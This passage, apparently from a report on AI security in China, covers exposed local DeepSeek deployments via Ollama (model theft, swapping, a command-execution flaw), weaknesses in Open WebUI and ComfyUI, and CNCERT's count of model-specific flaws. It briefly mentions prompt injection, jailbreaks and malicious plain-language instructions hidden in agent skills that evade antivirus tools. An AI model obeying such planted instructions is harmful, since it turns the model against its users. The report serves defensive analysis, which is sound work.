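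### Running DeepSeek locally

A firm that avoids outside add-ons still needs software to run its model. In early 2025, DeepSeek's website was often overloaded, and many people and companies began running its R1 model on their own machines. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Local deployment of DeepSeek carries risks!* examines the tools they used. The lab's website dates the article 18 February 2026, but the text says a flaw from 2024 occurred "last June". The findings therefore date from early 2025, and the versions the lab tested are now old.

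The most important of these tools was Ollama, which downloads models and runs them on a personal computer. Other programs control it through a network interface that generally had no password. In a normal installation, only programs on the same computer could reach this interface. But Ollama also came as a container, a ready-made package for servers, which opened the interface to the public internet by default and ran with full administrative rights.

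Anyone who found such a server could use its computing power for free or delete its models. They could also steal a private model by making the server upload it to one of their own. Or they could replace a model with a tampered one under the same name, and the owner would keep using it. Ollama versions before 0.1.34 also had a flaw, rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity, that let an attacker run commands on the machine. The lab cited an estimate of about 40,000 unprotected Ollama services on the internet.

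Two companion programs had similar weaknesses. Open WebUI, which adds a chat window to Ollama, had not checked the names of uploaded files, so an attacker could place a file anywhere on the machine by giving it a specially written name. ComfyUI, a program for generating images and video, relied on plug-ins by individual developers who paid little attention to security. Its latest version at the time had unpatched flaws, and Tencent Zhuque Lab advised against connecting it to the public internet.

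The Chinese security company QiAnXin (2025) reported in February that 88.9% of the privately deployed models it had detected were open to anyone without a password. QiAnXin found them with a service that maps machines reachable from the internet, so its count would probably leave out models behind company firewalls. The figure is therefore evidence that exposed models were common, but it doesn't establish what share of all private models were exposed.

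This evidence slightly supports Ding's case for the cloud, since a professional provider is less likely to leave a customer's model open to strangers. But an Ollama container is just as exposed on a rented cloud server as on an office machine. In either place, someone has to protect the model by restricting it to local connections or putting it behind a gateway that requires a login.

### Old flaws and new ones

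In China's first public test of large models on live services, 559 security researchers examined 15 models and applications from ten Chinese companies and found 281 vulnerabilities. CNCERT, the national emergency response centre for computer networks, classed 177 of them as specific to large models and 104 as traditional, which gives a rough indication of how much of the security risk is new. CNCERT reported the results in September 2025 in a notice that the law firm Merits & Tree (2025) summarises in *人工智能月刊* ("AI Monthly").

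By that count, 63% of the flaws were new in kind, but the boundary between new and old kinds is not that clear. CNCERT listed improper handling of outputs among the typical problems and called its effects severe. This usually means that an application runs a model's answer as a command, or displays it in a web page, without checking it first. Programmers have made the same mistake with text from human visitors for decades. CNCERT also found weak protection against requests that use up unlimited computing power, an attack that resembles the old practice of flooding a website with traffic. Prompt injection, which the testers found widely, is more plausibly new, because no one can fix it simply by separating commands from data.

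A count of vulnerabilities also doesn't measure how much damage each could do. One open Ollama server might harm a firm more than a dozen successful jailbreaks would. Researchers invited to test AI products will naturally look hard for AI problems, which could raise the share of new problems in the count.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, puts more weight on what has changed. In its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), on the governance of AI security, it argues that AI's risks take more varied forms than those of traditional network and data security, are harder to test for, and are poorly suited to existing management methods. This argument is convincing for skills. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *When AI Learns to Backstab* (2026) calls traditional code-auditing tools and antivirus software virtually powerless against threats hidden in natural language.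 That is too strong for skills like those in ClawHavoc, which installed conventional malware, but about right for plain-language instructions, which contain no code for these tools to inspect.

The argument is much less convincing for the local DeepSeek tools. A missing password is a familiar flaw with a well-known fix, and it persisted partly because of who was installing the software. Tencent Zhuque Lab illustrates this with a typical exchange in which the security team begs for a login on Ollama, the algorithm team replies that the documentation never mentioned one, and the operations team has never heard of the program.
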